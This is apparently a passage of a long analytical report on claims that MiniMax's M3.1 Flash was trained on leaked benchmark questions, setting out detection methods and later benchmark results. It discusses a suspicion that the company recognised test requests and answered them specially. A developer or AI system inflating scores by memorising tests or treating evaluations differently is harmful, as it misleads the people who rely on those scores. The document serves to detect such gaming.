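Mao Laoban could test the theory if he has records of when he first sent each question to a MiniMax model. M3 came out on 1 June, Space Bunny on 23 September and, as 财经网 reported, M3.1-Flash-Preview on 28 September. A question he sent to M3 in June could easily have ended up in M3.1 Flash's training data. One he first sent to the preview in October probably came too late, and one he had never sent to MiniMax could not have leaked this way. If the model had memorised the leaked questions, it should score much lower on the later questions than on the earlier ones, while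 other companies' models should show no such drop. If the later questions were just harder, every model's score should drop.

DoNews doesn't say whether he had tested M3 or Space Bunny on the old questions. If he hadn't sent those questions to any MiniMax model before the launch, this explanation of his result would fail.

### The guess about special treatment

Some Linux.do users guessed that MiniMax was also detecting tests as they came in and perhaps passing them to a larger model. The two tests fit this guess poorly. If MiniMax had recognised Mao Laoban's account or the way he writes his questions, it would have given the new questions the same help as the old ones, and M3.1 Flash would not have scored close to zero on them. A larger model would also probably have got Binkg's altered question right, as all the other models did. MiniMax could instead have kept a list of known questions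 with their answers and checked each request against it. That would produce high scores on old questions and failures on new ones, and a loose match might return RRP for the altered question. But this would be odd to build, because training the model on the same list would have much the same effect and leave less evidence.

### MiniMax's response

No public reply from MiniMax to the accusation has come to light, and the DoNews column quotes no comment from the company. MiniMax's launch post appeared on 19 October, before the dispute, so it can't be a reply. MiniMax published the model's weights four days later, as it had previously announced.

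A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt, since it may decide that answering two bloggers would only draw attention to them. Denials don't necessarily settle the matter either. Meta denied within days that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, with little effect. The accusation against M3.1 Flash had not driven all users away. In the week to 25 October, its free version processed about 13.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and ranked third, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 ranked first with 33.6 trillion.

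A simple denial from MiniMax wouldn't help much, but the company could say whether it stores API requests and trains on them. It could also search M3.1 Flash's training data for AA-Omniscience questions and publish the results, as the Soofi S consortium did with its own audit.

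## The release of the weights on 23 October, and what outsiders can check

MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash four days after the launch, so anyone with enough hardware can now test the model without going through the company. This makes some checks for contamination possible for the first time and others much more reliable, though none of them can show what anyone at MiniMax intended.

### What MiniMax released

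MiniMax's launch post had promised only that the weights would come "later". TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports that the release included instructions for running the model with SGLang and vLLM, two programs that many companies use to serve language models. MiniMax named ten chip makers whose hardware can run the model, including Huawei and Nvidia, and several cloud companies that host it, including Together AI and Fireworks.

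The model is too big for an ordinary computer because all 428 billion parameters have to be in memory. At four bits per parameter, they take up about 214 gigabytes, so a tester has to own or rent a server with several high-end processors.

Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, is labelled "minimax-community", which refers to MiniMax's own licence terms rather than a standard open-source licence. The page links to one paper, an earlier report on M3's sparse attention, so it doesn't cover what MiniMax trained M3.1 Flash on. The technical changes MiniMax described on release day, such as replacing full attention with sparse attention in the first three layers, concern speed and cost.

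As DoNews notes, MiniMax did not publish all its training material along with the weights. Outsiders found the rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because they could search it. A weights file contains only numbers, so nobody can search it for a sentence. Testers have to run the model and infer from its answers what its training data probably contained.

### Testing without MiniMax's servers

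Testers can run the published weights on their own machines, without an internet connection. MiniMax then never receives their questions, so it can't train a later model on them or give the test special treatment on its servers.

A cloud company that hosts the model offers much of the same protection with less effort, but the tester has to trust the company not to keep or share the questions.

Another advantage of the published weights is that they don't change. M3.1 Flash processed more than 100 trillion tokens within 72 hours of its launch, probably including some private test questions. MiniMax could have used those questions to train M4, but the copy that people downloaded on 23 October can't have been trained on anything written after that date.

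Testers can also use the weights to check the guess that MiniMax treated tests specially. They could send the 600 public AA-Omniscience questions to MiniMax's API and to their own copy, with the same instructions and reasoning effort. If both have a true accuracy of about 56%, chance should rarely produce a gap of more than six points. A much higher score through the API would suggest that the servers were adding something. Testers would first have to rule out differences in precision, because MiniMax runs most of the model at four bits per parameter, and a copy compressed differently may lose some factual knowledge.

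Outsiders already run the model. SemiAnalysis publishes reproducible results for it on various chips, but these measure speed and cost, not contamination. On 27 October, Shuzhi Benliu wrote that more tests were still needed to explain why the altered question produced different results in English and Chinese.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A model that has memorised a question can often complete it when given the opening words. To test for this, the tester gives the model the first part of a question as plain text and sets it to always pick the most likely next token, so that the output isn't random. The tester then compares the model's continuation with the real one, either by counting exact matches or by using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

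*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applied this to MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed a large share of them word for word. Another model in the same comparison did much worse:

| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions | Comparison model, exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
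| 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% |

When shown only 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer for 63.8% of the problems. It is hard to see how a model could do this so often without having seen the problems before, since the missing part usually contains information needed to solve them.

The method can raise false alarms because some endings are easy to guess. Many problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, involve a fraction in lowest terms and end by asking for the sum of its numerator and denominator, so a model that has learned the style can write the last few words of a problem it has never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that, with 80% of the problem visible, even the strict exact-match test flagged 6.2% of the problems from AIME 2026, which came out after every model in the study. With 60% visible, the looser ROUGE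 test flagged up to 6.7% of recent AIME problems.

These error rates are far too low to explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6%, and *How Much Is Left Matters* doesn't dispute that the model is contaminated. But the error rates would matter a lot if someone accused a model because it had completed 5% of a test.

The method can also miss contamination. The study tested the R1-Distill models, which are Qwen2.5-Math models given another round of training. The test flags the original models heavily but found almost no recall in the retrained ones. If they inherited any knowledge of the problems, the later training hid it from this test. M3.1 Flash has also had a lot of later training, so a failure to complete AA-Omniscience questions wouldn't clear it.

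Sometimes a model continues past the question that the tester began. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a question from OpenBookQA, a public science quiz. The model answered it, then wrote the following questions from the test file in the right order, with their options and correct answers, until it reached the length limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it continued with the next problems and their worked solutions. This is much stronger evidence than one completed sentence, because a model can't work out the order of a test file from its knowledge of science.

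M3.1 Flash is a finished assistant, not a base model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, so it may be less likely to recite a file in this way, even if it has memorised one.

Testers generally need the weights for this method. A typical API wraps every message in markers that prompt the model to reply as an assistant, so the model tends to respond to the fragment instead of continuing it. With the weights, a tester can leave the markers out.

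Artificial Analysis could learn the most from this test, because it has 5,400 private questions and can now give M3.1 Flash their opening words without sending them to MiniMax. If the model completed many of them word for word, and other models of similar ability didn't, the questions almost certainly leaked. Mao Laoban could do the same with the old questions from his private ranking.

### Comparing the probabilities of two wordings

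A model may have learned a test question even if it can't recite it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. A tester can therefore check whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the question's original wording.

To do this, the tester writes a new version of each question that has the same meaning and the same answer. The model then processes both versions, and the tester calculates the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens in each:

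$$L(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A number closer to zero means the model gave the wording a higher probability. The preference for the original wording is $d = L(\text{original}) - L(\text{reworded})$, which the tester averages over many questions.

The result means little without a comparison model, because some preference for the original wording is normal. People often make a sentence clumsier when they reword it. Suppose the suspect model has an average preference of 0.8 and a comparison model has one of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). The excess of 0.6 means that the probability the suspect model assigns to each original token, relative to the reworded version, is on average about 1.8 times the comparison model's ($e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$). If this held over several hundred questions, it would be hard to attribute to clumsy rewording.

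A preference for the AA-Omniscience questions could still have an innocent cause. A program built around GPT-5 generated them, so a model trained on a lot of GPT-5's output might prefer their style without having been trained on any of the questions. Artificial Analysis could check this by comparing the model's preference on public and private questions, since the same program generated both. A preference for GPT-5's style would appear in both groups, while training on the published questions alone would produce a larger preference in the public group.

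The method can also miss memorisation. In later training, developers often train the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, so it can memorise the answers while the probability it gives to the questions' wording barely rises. Training on reworded questions would weaken the signal too. The tester could measure the probability of the correct answer instead, but a model that knows the fact without having memorised the test question also gives that answer a high probability.

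This test usually needs the weights as well, because it requires the model's probability for every token of a text the tester supplies. Most commercial APIs provide at most the probabilities of the tokens the model writes.

### Altering many questions

Binkg's single altered question could be expanded into a proper test. The tester would choose the questions in advance, change the condition that decides each answer, and have an expert confirm the new answers. They would then give every model both versions several times and count how often it answers the altered version correctly and how often it gives the old answer instead.

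This requires only the model's replies, not the weights. Running the model locally is still a good idea, because it keeps the altered questions out of the training data for the next model.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose, pairing solvable engineering problems with impossible twins to see whether models would notice the difference. Its results show how easily small samples can mislead. In one comparison, only seven pairs had replies from both models. One model did better on six of them, and the other on none. A 6–0 split has about a 3% probability by chance, but this rose to 12.5% after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons at once.

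Repeating the test was just as important. When the researchers reran two comparisons between older and newer versions of a model about a day later, only one of the two gaps held up. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of 25 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time, although the margins of error for their first-run scores overlapped.

Even the best models sometimes get a question wrong when it is changed slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 new questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

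Memorisation can't explain those failures, because the questions were new. Much of the fall is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent answers right will get all four right only 89% of the time. The test is also harder for models than AA-Omniscience would be in its demands on visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

A tester who found that M3.1 Flash lost ten points on altered questions would therefore have learned very little without knowing how much models of similar ability lose on the same questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 would be fairer comparisons than Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly and colleagues also compared how many families a model could solve at least once with how many it solved consistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least.

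### A hypothetical test with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester gives 200 pairs of original and altered questions to a suspect model and to a control model that nobody suspects. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Result on a pair | Control model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 120 | 102 |
| Only the original right | 30 | 68 |
| Only the altered version right | 10 | 8 |
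| Both versions wrong | 40 | 22 |
| Score on the originals | 75% | 85% |
| Score on the altered versions | 65% | 55% |
| Loss | 10 points | 30 points |

The suspect does better than the control on the originals and worse on the altered versions, and it loses 20 points more. To see whether chance could produce this, let $b$ be the number of pairs on which a model gets only the original right, $c$ the number on which it gets only the altered version right, and $n$ the number of pairs. The standard error of the loss, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

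$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

This is 3.1 points for the control and 3.8 for the suspect. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{3.1^2+3.8^2}\approx 4.9\text{ points}$$

The observed difference of 20 points is about four times as large. Chance would produce a gap of that size roughly once in 20,000 such tests.

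The tester would most likely learn nothing useful from a single pair. The control model, which has memorised nothing, gets the original right and the altered version wrong on 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%. The suspect does so on 34%, so a single such result is only about 2.3 times as likely to come from the suspect as from the control. With 20 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. Detecting a gap of this size would take at least about 50 pairs, and even then the result would be borderline.

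Even a gap far outside chance might not come from contamination, because the suspect model might be bad at detecting small changes in any text. To check this, the tester could write 200 new pairs after 23 October, whose originals can't be in the weights. If the suspect model again lost 20 points more than the control, the cause would be this general weakness rather than contamination. If the excess disappeared, memorised questions would be a much better explanation.

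The wrong answers would also help distinguish memorisation from a lack of knowledge. A model that has memorised the test should tend to give the original answer to the altered question, as M3.1 Flash did with Binkg's, while one that merely lacks knowledge should make more varied mistakes.

### Comparing old and new questions

The tester can also leave the questions unaltered and compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data, which is roughly what Mao Laoban did. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about when the data ended. With the published weights, they can use 23 October as a safe limit, because the model can't have been trained on later questions. This method also works through an API, but only if the tester knows that the company hasn't updated the model in the meantime.

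New questions may be harder than old ones, so the tester again has to subtract a control model's drop in score. The method also needs more questions than an altered-question test, because the old and new questions don't form pairs. With 100 old and 100 new questions, the difference between two models' drops could have a margin of error of up to 20 points. A test of that size could confirm a collapse from nearly full marks to nearly zero, if other models' scores didn't also collapse, but it couldn't detect moderate contamination.

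Finding no difference doesn't clear a model either. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that scores did not depend on the year of the exam, but warns that this doesn't rule out memorisation, because the exams and answer keys were public. A model that had seen all of them would not be expected to do worse on any particular year. The models may also have looked up answers on the web during the test, which is impossible on an offline machine.

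In the same study, models given exam questions in two languages chose the same option only 75% to 83% of the time. Answers therefore change with the language fairly often, so Shuzhi Benliu's single Chinese result, in which the answer to the altered question differed from the English one, is weaker evidence of memorised English wording than it may seem.

### Comparing public and private AA-Omniscience questions

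Artificial Analysis already has M3.1 Flash's graded answers to all 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions, so it could publish the model's accuracy on the 600 public questions and the 5,400 private ones separately without running a new test. The comparison would be useful because models generally score about the same on both sets.

If M3.1 Flash had memorised all the public questions and none of the private ones, its overall accuracy of 56.2% would mean 100% on the public questions and about 51% on the private ones, an obvious gap. Memorising fewer questions would be harder to detect. The margin of error for the gap is about four points, which is roughly what the model would gain on the public questions by memorising a tenth of them.

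| Result for M3.1 Flash | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Much higher on the public questions | MiniMax probably trained it on the published questions, by accident or on purpose. The private score would be the better guide to its knowledge. |
| About equal | There is no sign of training on the public questions alone. The model may have the knowledge, or MiniMax may have had both sets. |
| Much higher on the private questions | This would be very odd. MiniMax might have filtered out the published questions but trained on private ones it had collected. |

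An equal result would not test Binkg's theory about M3's API. To do that, Artificial Analysis would need to write several hundred new questions from the same kinds of documents and run them on its own copy of the weights.

If other models scored about the same on the new questions as on the old ones, an accuracy near 56% for M3.1 Flash would mean that its factual knowledge was real. If MiniMax had trained it on thousands of leaked questions, its accuracy should instead fall towards what it would have scored without them, which might be anywhere from 26% to 50%. With 600 new questions, the margin of error would be about four points, so even a fall to 50% should be detectable.

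## M3.1 Flash on private and new tests, October to December 2026

M3.1 Flash has done fairly well on tests it was less likely to have memorised. It passed 41 of 43 questions on a data-analysis test built by researchers at Plotly, a maker of charting software, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It scored 13 points lower on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which relies more on private questions, than on version 4, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017's score fell by the same amount. Neither result suggests that memorised public questions account for most of M3.1 Flash's improvement, though MiniMax could have seen some of the private questions.

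### The wind-power test

According to Shuzhi Benliu, the Plotly and Mila test connects a model to a simulated database of 20 million wind power records. The model has to write its own queries, do the calculations and answer business questions. Some questions are traps, such as one that asks how much solar power was produced, where the model should notice that the database covers only wind. The researchers also hid five patterns in the data for models to discover by themselves.

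| Result | Space Bunny, September | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions passed, out of 43 | 38 | 41 |
| Hidden patterns found, out of 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Median time per question | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also passed 41. Space Bunny's 38 tied it with GLM-5.3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and placed it among the best models with open weights.

With only 43 questions, a score of 41 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 85% to 99%, so M3.1 Flash could still be noticeably worse than Opus 5.5 at this kind of work. Its improvement over Space Bunny could also be due to chance. If M3.1 Flash passed every question Space Bunny had passed and three more, a result that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

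M3.1 Flash took five times as long per question, so it probably found more of the hidden patterns because it did more work. MiniMax may have trained it to explore data more thoroughly, or the researchers may have chosen a higher reasoning effort setting. Shuzhi Benliu doesn't give the setting.

M3.1 Flash failed only two questions in total, so it fell for at most two of the traps, despite its hallucination rate of 92.8% on AA-Omniscience. A model can do well on one test and very badly on the other because they require different skills. In the wind-power test, a model can search the database and see that there is no solar data. On AA-Omniscience, it has no tools and has to judge whether its own memory is reliable.

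### Whether MiniMax could have seen the wind-power questions

Shuzhi Benliu's column is the only known account of this test, and it doesn't say whether the researchers had published the questions or the database. But the questions had almost certainly reached MiniMax before M3.1 Flash came out. Nobody else had Space Bunny's weights in September, so the researchers must have sent their questions to servers that MiniMax ran or rented. Space Bunny appeared on 23 September, so MiniMax would have had the questions for at most 26 days before the launch.

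Space Bunny's score of 38, which is still strong, is therefore the safer one to rely on, unless the researchers had already tested M3 or another MiniMax model.

These questions would also have been harder to exploit than a factual quiz. A model working on a database sends queries and receives extracts from the data, so MiniMax's logs could have contained the questions and those extracts, but probably not all 20 million records. To train M3.1 Flash on the five questions that Space Bunny failed, MiniMax would have needed the right answers, which Space Bunny hadn't produced. The three hidden patterns that Space Bunny missed would have been even harder to recover from the logs. If the database was public, MiniMax could have worked out the answers and patterns from it, but there is no sign that it did.

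### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October, eight days after the launch of M3.1 Flash. The new version has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), each worth a quarter of the total. The weights come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private questions or answers |
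|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete 91 office tasks and deliver files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 business tasks across online services | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 tasks by typing commands | 10% | No |
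| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out 70 scientific research tasks | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 difficult academic questions | 10% | No |

Private tests make up 60% of version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis had been adding private tests since September, and version 4.3 had already raised their share above 40%, according to the announcement reproduced in the newsletter The Code. Version 5 therefore increased the private share by less than 20 percentage points.

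Other changes were at least as large. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index, together make up 30% of it. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Artificial Analysis also deliberately made the physics test harder by removing, from an original 70 problems, the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

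The tests also became more expensive to run. According to Shuzhi Benliu, the average task on version 4 cost $0.22 with M3.1 Flash and $0.51 with M3. On version 5.0.1, the average more than doubled for both models, probably because the tasks were longer.

### How far the scores fell

Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. M3's score, for example, had already fallen from 55 in June to 29 in October as the tests changed. So a lower score on version 5 doesn't mean that a model got worse or that its earlier score was dishonest.

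The useful comparison is between M3.1 Flash and models that faced the same change of tests:

| Model | Version 4 | Version 5 | Fall | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 42 | 29 | 13 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 45 | 32 | 13 | 71% |
| M3 | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 54 | 46 | About 8 | About 85% |

The scores of 29 and 19 come from Artificial Analysis's page for MiniMax's models, which uses version 5.0.1. Kimi's earlier score is an estimate. Pearl cites a gap between the best proprietary and open models of 12 points before Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived and three points with it. If DeepSeek's 45 was the best open score before Kimi arrived, the best proprietary model had 57 and Kimi had 54.

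M3.1 Flash was three points behind DeepSeek's model both before and after the change. If M3.1 Flash had depended much more on public questions than DeepSeek's model did, the gap should have widened. However, this comparison could miss small differences. The scores are rounded, and Leiphone gives M3.1 Flash 43 points on version 4 as of 20 October, which would make its fall 14 points. DeepSeek's model is also an imperfect control, because nobody has shown that its scores were free of contamination.

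Although M3.1 Flash's lead over M3 shrank from 13 points to 10, it grew slightly as a share of M3's score, from 45% to 53%. This is some evidence of real improvement, but it isn't conclusive. The whole lead could in principle come from the 70% of the index that had appeared in some form before, if M3.1 Flash beat M3 by an average of about 14 points on those tests and had no lead on the two new ones, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Separate scores for the new tests would settle this.

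M3.1 Flash's overall rank on version 5 is unclear, because the page with its score compares it only with M3. It ranked third at best among models with published weights in late October, since DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3 both scored 32. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36.

Artificial Analysis once placed M3 ten points above the median for large models with open weights, but places it four points below on the harder tests of version 5.0.2. The comparison group probably changed. In early November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5 score, so newer models may have made up more of the group.

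### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from fourth to ninth

Kimi K3.1 Pro debuted in fourth place the week before version 5 came out and fell to ninth in the new version. Pearl connects the fall with benchmaxxing but also gives a rival explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu. Hsu thinks American models are ahead in mathematics and science because the Chinese laboratories he has talked to "have not prioritized this area at all".

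Kimi finished 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight gives its effect on the index, so readers can use the published scores to calculate how much of Kimi's deficit comes from private questions and how much from science. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* ("Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 goes live").

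| Test | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the index, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.08 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |
| Total | | | | 11.53 |

Nearly all of the deficit comes from these four tests, and more of it comes from the two with public questions than from the two private ones. If Kimi had fallen mainly because it could no longer rely on memorised questions, the private tests should account for more. Hsu's explanation fits much better, because the three tests of science and academic subjects account for about 8.5 of the 12 points.

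DeepSeek's model is further evidence that private questions don't hurt every Chinese model. It scored 28% on FrontierCode, which has private tasks, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which doesn't. On FrontierCode it even beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which 杨 lists at 25.7%, although Gemini was 18 points ahead on the overall index.

Benchmaxxing could still explain part of Kimi's result. Kimi leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test with public tasks, but is more than 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode. Heavy practice on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench could produce that contrast. Public questions help a model only if its developer had time to collect them, and those in Terminal-Bench-Science may have been too new. That explanation fits HLE-Diamond less well, because it is a refined selection of questions from an older test, Humanity's Last Exam.

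Hsu's explanation could also apply to M3.1 Flash, since MiniMax advertised its skill at office work, coding and computer security, not at research physics. Artificial Analysis reports that most of the open-weight models it tested scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. A model that scores 10% gets 1.5 of the test's 15 points, which lowers its total whether or not it has memorised anything.

Reasoning effort is another possible cause. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, and Artificial Analysis found that these settings matter more in version 5 than in version 4.3. A cheap model that reasons less may therefore fall behind in version 5 for reasons unrelated to private questions.

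### AA-Omniscience in version 5

Version 5 gives AA-Omniscience the same weight as version 4.3 did. The jump in factual knowledge that made Binkg suspicious therefore still adds only about 0.2 points to M3.1 Flash's score, because the model's wrong guesses cancel most of the gain in accuracy. Almost all of its ten-point lead over M3 on version 5 must come from the other eight tests, unless its results on the revised questions were very different. Removing 30 percentage points of its accuracy, the most that M3's results suggested could plausibly come from memorisation, would still leave M3.1 Flash seven points ahead.

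The revised test could still help check Binkg's suspicion. Artificial Analysis removed the old public questions, including the one Binkg altered, as well as questions that had become too easy, and added new ones. If it wrote the new questions after June, MiniMax can't have collected them from M3's API that month. Artificial Analysis could compare M3.1 Flash's accuracy on the new questions with its accuracy on private questions carried over from the old test. If M3.1 Flash did much worse on the new ones while other models did not, Binkg's theory would look much more plausible. The overall index score can't show this, because even a ten-point fall in accuracy would lower it by only one point.

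### Other private tests

Mao Laoban's Zhizhi ranking is the only private test on which M3.1 Flash is known to have done badly, and he hasn't published enough detail for anyone to compare it with the results above.

M3.1 Flash's reported success on one private test is doubtful, because Caijing probably mislabelled MiniMax's own result on another test. In an article labelled as company publicity, Caijing puts M3.1 Flash among the very top models on AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis runs that test with tasks it keeps private, in collaboration with Zapier, the software company that created the original AutomationBench. But MiniMax's launch table used version 1.0.6 of the original, and Leiphone describes M3.1 Flash's first place as a result on that version.

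M3.1 Flash's first place also depended on which models MiniMax included in its table. It scored 62.2 there, while Gemini 4 Argon leads AutomationBench-AA with 78%. The two versions of the benchmark may not be directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that M3.1 Flash ranks first among all models.

### Hands-on reviews after the launch

Reviewers who invent their own tasks mostly avoid the problem of memorised questions, but their results are harder to interpret because the reviewers usually try one task once and judge the outcome by eye.

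Leiphone, whose article is promotional in tone, gave M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model a hand-drawn plan of a school campus and a table of building sizes. Each had to check the layout for conflicts, write a program to build the campus in 3D and turn it into an interactive web page. Both succeeded and got the six building numbers right. M3.1 Flash took 55.4 minutes, and DeepSeek's model took about 121.

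The time difference may have little to do with the models. Leiphone ran M3.1 Flash in MiniMax's own coding tool and DeepSeek's model in OpenCode, and a model can take very different numbers of steps in different tools. Leiphone also stresses that both jobs cost about ¥6.50, which is true at DeepSeek's peak price. At its off-peak price, which is half that, DeepSeek's job would have cost about ¥3.26.

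Leiphone also mentions a developer, Hassan, who had M3.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each design a web page for a hardware product. M3.1 Flash cost $0.014 and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.22, and M3.1 Flash finished about four times as fast. Hassan was happy with its design. Leiphone cautions that one developer's test can't show how good a model is in general.

Shuzhi Benliu, whose column is not promotional, asked M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model for a four-second animation of an armoured orange cat facing a roaring dragon, based on two reference pictures. Neither model did clearly better. M3.1 Flash's animation lasted about four seconds and had more movement, but its characters differed from the pictures. DeepSeek's model kept the characters consistent, but its animation lasted 6.2 seconds and mostly switched between two scenes.

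| Review | Promotional | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leiphone: 3D campus | Yes, in tone | Both models completed the job; M3.1 Flash was faster in a different tool |
| Hassan: product page, reported by Leiphone | Reported in a promotional article | Hassan liked M3.1 Flash's page, which cost far less than Opus 5.5's |
| Shuzhi Benliu: cat and dragon | No | M3.1 Flash had more movement; DeepSeek's model followed the pictures better |

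M3.1 Flash can clearly do useful work on previously unpublished tasks. It roughly matched DeepSeek's model in direct comparisons, which is consistent with their three-point gap on version 5. These results don't rule out memorisation on particular benchmarks, since a capable model can also have inflated scores.

### M4 in December

MiniMax's next model, M4, came out in December and scored 47 on version 5.0.2. Artificial Analysis ranks it 41st of 99 models in its price class, and its score is four points above the median. M4 produced 143 million output tokens during the tests, about twice the median, so long reasoning may explain part of the score.

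M4's high score on a mostly private index is in one respect weaker evidence in MiniMax's favor than M3.1 Flash's score. Weeks before M4 appeared, Artificial Analysis had finished testing M3.1 Flash on version 5 of the index. If it sent the private questions through MiniMax's API, the company had another opportunity to collect them, though there is no evidence that it did. MiniMax also hasn't released M4's weights, so testers can't examine the model offline as they can M3.1 Flash.
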